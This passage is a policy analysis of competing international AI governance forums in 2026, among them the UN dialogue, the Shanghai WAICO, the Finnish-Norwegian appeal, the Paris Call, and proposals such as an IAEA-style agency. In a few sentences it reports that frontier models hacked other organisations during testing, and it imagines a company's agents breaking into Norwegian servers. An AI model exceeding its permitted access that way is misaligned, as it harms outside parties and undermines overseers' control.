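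The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging. First, AI holds promise for development but has wide effects on society, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit. Third, human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for them to meet.

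None of this is binding. A co-chairs' summary is two people's account of a discussion, so a government that disagrees with it has no agreement to withdraw from. Under the Toronto group's rules for scoring summits, none of the four points would count as a commitment, because none contains a distinct action that an analyst could check. The points also leave out the harder subjects of thresholds, testing before release and penalties.

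The General Assembly asked only for a discussion and got one, so it would be unfair to call this a broken promise. In the centre's commentary, Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder, because all members have to move beyond the lowest common denominator together. The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under new co-chairs who are expected to work towards common understandings on priority subjects.

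Two days is very little time for that. If each of the 193 members spoke for only five minutes, the speeches would take about sixteen hours and fill both days. Any real agreement therefore has to be worked out in the months between sessions, but as with the AI summits, the people in charge change just as that work starts.

### The Shanghai organisation

Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) notes that China first proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement within a year. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, alongside China. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and works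 through "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". It aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

The Chinese state news agency's reports of the founding mention no budget, membership dues, voting rules or first project. Treaties of this kind usually take effect only after a set number of signatories have ratified them, so the signing may not have been the last step. The clearest offer came from China the next day. President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report.

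As with the International AI Safety Report, one committed government is paying, so funding doesn't have to wait for 29 finance ministries, but that government could also stop paying. Wide aims are another risk, as the Global Partnership on AI showed.

WAICO's early work overlaps most with the UN's plans to build AI capacity in poorer countries, and much less with the work of the safety institutes. The UN's proposed $3 billion fund has no known contributors. A ministry in Laos that needs trained staff may get them sooner through WAICO than through the UN, which is one reason for having more than one forum.

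UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. Two months later, he signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, which asks UN members to explore creating a different institution.

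### What Finland and Norway asked for

The appeal followed a summer of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September several technology leaders, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, did not go that far. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

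1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

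Press counts of the signatories differ. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report, refers to 22 states, but the list has 22 people from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

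France is not on the list, and neither are the United States, China or Britain, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. France's position is easy to misread because it launched its own appeal in November, signed by Finland and Norway, among others.

The text commits its signatories to very little. It creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no compulsory tests. "Mandatory" testing needs a law, and most signatories have no frontier developer to regulate. Norway could make tests a condition of selling a model there, but it couldn't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The EU has more influence because its market is large and its AI Act already applies to foreign companies.

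The third demand also depends on thresholds that governments have already failed to produce. An institution can't call states together when a model crosses a threshold until somebody has set one. Nine of the twenty countries and the EU promised in Seoul to develop proposals for thresholds by the Paris summit, but no joint proposal appeared.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, and that governments have lost control of the companies rather than the technology. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the AI Act and the laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that existing law would work faster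 where it applies. But it does less for countries like Kenya or Singapore, which can be harmed by a model but have little power over the company that made it. Governments can do both, though officials who spend the autumn on declarations have less time for enforcement.

### The American refusal and China's position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, The Irish Times reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. After meeting Xi in Washington, Trump explained why he didn't want closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

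China did not sign the appeal either, but it does not oppose international oversight through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should soon form a consensus-based global framework. Fu also attacked "exclusive small circles", meaning an American project to make Western AI supply chains less dependent on China. A consensus-based framework would give China a veto over its content, so China risks little by supporting one until someone proposes inspections.

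The two governments did agree on one thing, which was to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. The promise is narrow, names the two parties and specifies what they will set up, and in those respects it is better designed than most of the declarations. It also shows that states that reject a global institution may still accept one of its functions.

### What has happened since September

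The largest step came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, many by video. They included leaders from eight countries, the US Treasury secretary, UN and OECD representatives, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and executives from seven companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for the Safety of Artificial Intelligence, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail.

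Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the existing network of safety institutes. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to report known risks, open their models to qualified independent experts and create ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

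The French presidency called the declaration the first to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is generous, since sixteen companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The new element is that companies and governments signed the same text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the seven companies, and notes that the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Mistral's record on its Seoul promise is a reason for some caution about its signature.

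The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the German news agency dpa's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. All but France had signed the September appeal seven weeks earlier. No EU officials were on the list of participants, and dpa asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU. The next table compares some leading governments' positions.

| Government | September appeal | Paris Call | Network of safety institutes |
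|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Member |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Not a member |
| Finland, the Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Only through the EU |
| Germany | Signed | Not among the signatories | Only through the EU |
| Kenya, Singapore, Australia | Signed | Not among the signatories | Members |
| France | Not signed | Signed | Member |
| United Kingdom, Japan | Not signed | Took part, not among the signatories | Members |
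| United States | Not signed | Treasury secretary took part, not among the signatories | Member |
| China | Not signed | Not among the signatories | Not a member |

Canada is the only country in all three groups. The Paris signatories want to build on the network's methods, but only two of them, Canada and France, belong to it in their own right.

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to share practice on testing and to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. On 24 November Guterres urged governments to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), by which time he will have left office.

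The next day, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The Assembly had created the dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The texts differ, so the two decisions don't show exactly how support has changed, but fewer than half of the 183 governments that took part backed a fairly mild text. That is a poor sign for hopes that the UN will soon negotiate an inspection agency. The EU's objection is particularly awkward because the Commission's president had signed the September appeal to UN members two months earlier.

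### What overlap costs

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) set out the main theory for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*, using the history of other international regimes to compare one central body with many scattered ones. A central body would have more political weight and waste less effort. But it could be slow to build and hard to change, and it would have to trade off strict rules against wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but a badly designed one that governments could not undo might be worse than fragmentation.

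Duplicated meetings are the simplest problem, and they burden small ministries most. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes, takes part in the UN dialogue and signed the September appeal. Its officials must also prepare for the Geneva summit in June 2027, seven weeks after the dialogue in New York. The United States can send a different team to each. The need for coordination grows faster than the number of forums. Five forums form ten pairs that might need to consult each other, and eight form 28. Most pairs will never need to talk, so this is an upper limit, but it explains why each new forum creates work beyond its own staffing.

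Another problem is that states can take a question to whichever forum suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. A government that dislikes outside testing could point to its membership of WAICO as proof that it takes AI governance seriously. It is too early to know whether any founding member will do this. Tokayev's two signatures suggest a milder approach, in which a government joins every body on offer and waits to see which one matters.

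The most serious consequence for safety is unclear responsibility. Incident reporting is an example. Suppose a Californian company finds that its agents have broken into servers in Norway. State law requires it to tell the Californian authorities, and Washington might use its hotline to warn Beijing. The signatories of the September appeal want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and those of the Paris Call have promised stronger early warning and will study a special mechanism for it. Norway signed both texts, but neither has created an office to receive the report and pass it to the Norwegian government. The problem is more that several groups have announced this work and no one has been hired to do it than that several bodies are duplicating it.

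### What overlap buys

Having several forums also protects against the loss of any one of them. If American pressure or a lack of money stopped the UN dialogue, the network of institutes and the summits would continue. If the network and the summits ended, the UN dialogue would continue, and WAICO's members would still have a forum.

Separate forums can also try different methods. The Paris signatories are attempting a public repository of test results, China is offering training, and the hotline covers incidents between two rivals. A single negotiation covering all of this would probably have produced none of it by now, because the slowest issue would have held up the rest. Separate forums also let rivals take part without joining each other's institutions. The United States seems unlikely to join a body in Shanghai, and China seems unlikely to join a group of democracies. Ifri (2025), a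 French research institute, describes the international framework for AI as the product of many players with often divergent interests. If rivalry is the reason the forums overlap, merging them would not end the disputes between their members.

Later work has mostly leaned towards improving existing institutions. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024) argued in *Global AI governance* that strengthening the present loose set of institutions was the most desirable and most realistic path, given the competition between states. Kerry and colleagues reached a similar view when they argued for a network.

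The little measured evidence on overlap between organisations does not show large harm. Julia Gray found no clear link between more competitors and weaker organisations in her trade study, and subjects with a lead organisation do only slightly better in the Toronto scores. The strongest AI example is still the duplication between the Global Partnership and the OECD.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggested watching whether a fragmented system organises itself or is simply inadequate. The record of 2026 is mixed. The Paris signatories chose to use the network's methods instead of inventing new ones, and the Safety Report narrowed its scope to make room for the UN panel. But two appeals on the same risks came out within seven weeks. Five governments signed both, and neither text assigned the follow-up to anyone.

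### An agency like the nuclear one

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb personally prefers a similar agency within the UN, but he told Politico that the options should stay open so that people do not reject the idea just because of the UN label.

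A country first declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors check the records against what they find, using measurements, seals and cameras. If the figures don't match, the inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer the case to the Security Council. An AI version would need an agreed threshold, a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and evaluators with access to the model before release. It would then have to convene governments within days, because developers bring out new models every few weeks. The September text provides for convening governments but gives them no power to act once they have met.

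Supporters of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA rarely mention that the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and that each can veto action in the Security Council. Two of the five, the United States and China, have most of the world's AI computing power. A close copy of the IAEA would therefore inspect mainly countries that have no frontier models. Without American consent, the agency could still set standards and train evaluators, but it could not verify much.

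Speed is another difficulty. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957, with the Soviet Union on board.

### A framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. Under this approach, governments first agree on principles, regular meetings and a secretariat, then add binding limits in later protocols. The ozone regime grew quickly this way, but the 1992 climate convention's first protocol with binding targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005.

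The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It began drafting the convention in 2022 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Five immediate ratifications would have brought it into force on 1 January 2025, but it was still not in force a year after it opened for signature.

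The delay is weak evidence of whether the signatories meant it, because ratification puts the text before parliaments that have other business, and governments often change their own law first. But even with goodwill, a frontier AI treaty that opened for signature in 2027 might not bind anyone before 2029. Governments may also leave things out of a treaty to get signatures. The Council's convention lets them exempt national security, and it largely excludes research on systems that developers have not yet released, the stage at which the summer's incidents happened.

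A framework convention is still the design most likely to include China, since it fits Fu's call for consensus, but it has little chance with the present American government.

### A network of expert bodies or a fast-built club

Extending the network of safety institutes would be the least ambitious choice. Members already have staff and a shared guide to testing, so new countries could join without a treaty. Norway's agreement with Britain is a step in that direction. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked at the G7 summit in June for a forum that sets "globally accepted standards for testing" and provides impartial analysis. The network could come to do much of this, but it can't require a company to submit a model or a government to act on a bad result. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister,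 Sanae Takaichi, similarly backed more exchanges on risk assessment while stressing that states may take different approaches to monitoring models.

A club is a small group that accepts stricter rules and keeps some benefit for its members. At the June summit, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together and keep it from authoritarian regimes. The obvious benefit is access to the best models. Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models, so members could see what exclusion might mean. But the US government controls that access, and a club without the United States would lack most of the developers and have little to offer its members.

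The Paris Call partly gets around this because American companies signed it even though their government did not. The companies could start evaluations and incident reporting under their commitments without a treaty. But those commitments would last only as long as the US government allowed, and in June it took Anthropic's models offline with a single order.

| Design | Nearest example and how long it took | What it could do first | Main obstacle |
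|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | IAEA: about three and a half years from proposal to opening | Standards and training for evaluators | Needs American and Chinese consent to inspect |
| Framework convention | Council of Europe: over two years to draft, not in force a year after opening | Regular meetings and a secretariat | Ratification, and weak early duties |
| Network of expert bodies | Safety institutes: six months from promise to opening | Shared tests and methods | No power over companies or governments |
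| Fast-built club | Paris Call: under five months from the G7 summit to signature | Incident alerts, public test results | Few members, and the United States outside |

Some designs are faster to set up partly because they require less of governments. A network whose members agree on how to run a test took six months, compared with three and a half years for an agency that can enter a reactor. Governments could start with the Paris repository and an incident office, then move to a treaty once there is a working practice for it to cover. But ministers might settle for the early steps and never agree the treaty. Setting a date to review whether to negotiate one would reduce that risk, though neither the September text nor the French account of the Paris Call includes such a date.

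Støre also looked to the G7 and the G20, which he finds more focused than the UN. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI at the front of the agenda. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and neither appeal does. It has no staff to run an incident office, so the leaders would have to name a body to host one. The Toronto researchers could at least choose a promise made there as one of the commitments they score each year.
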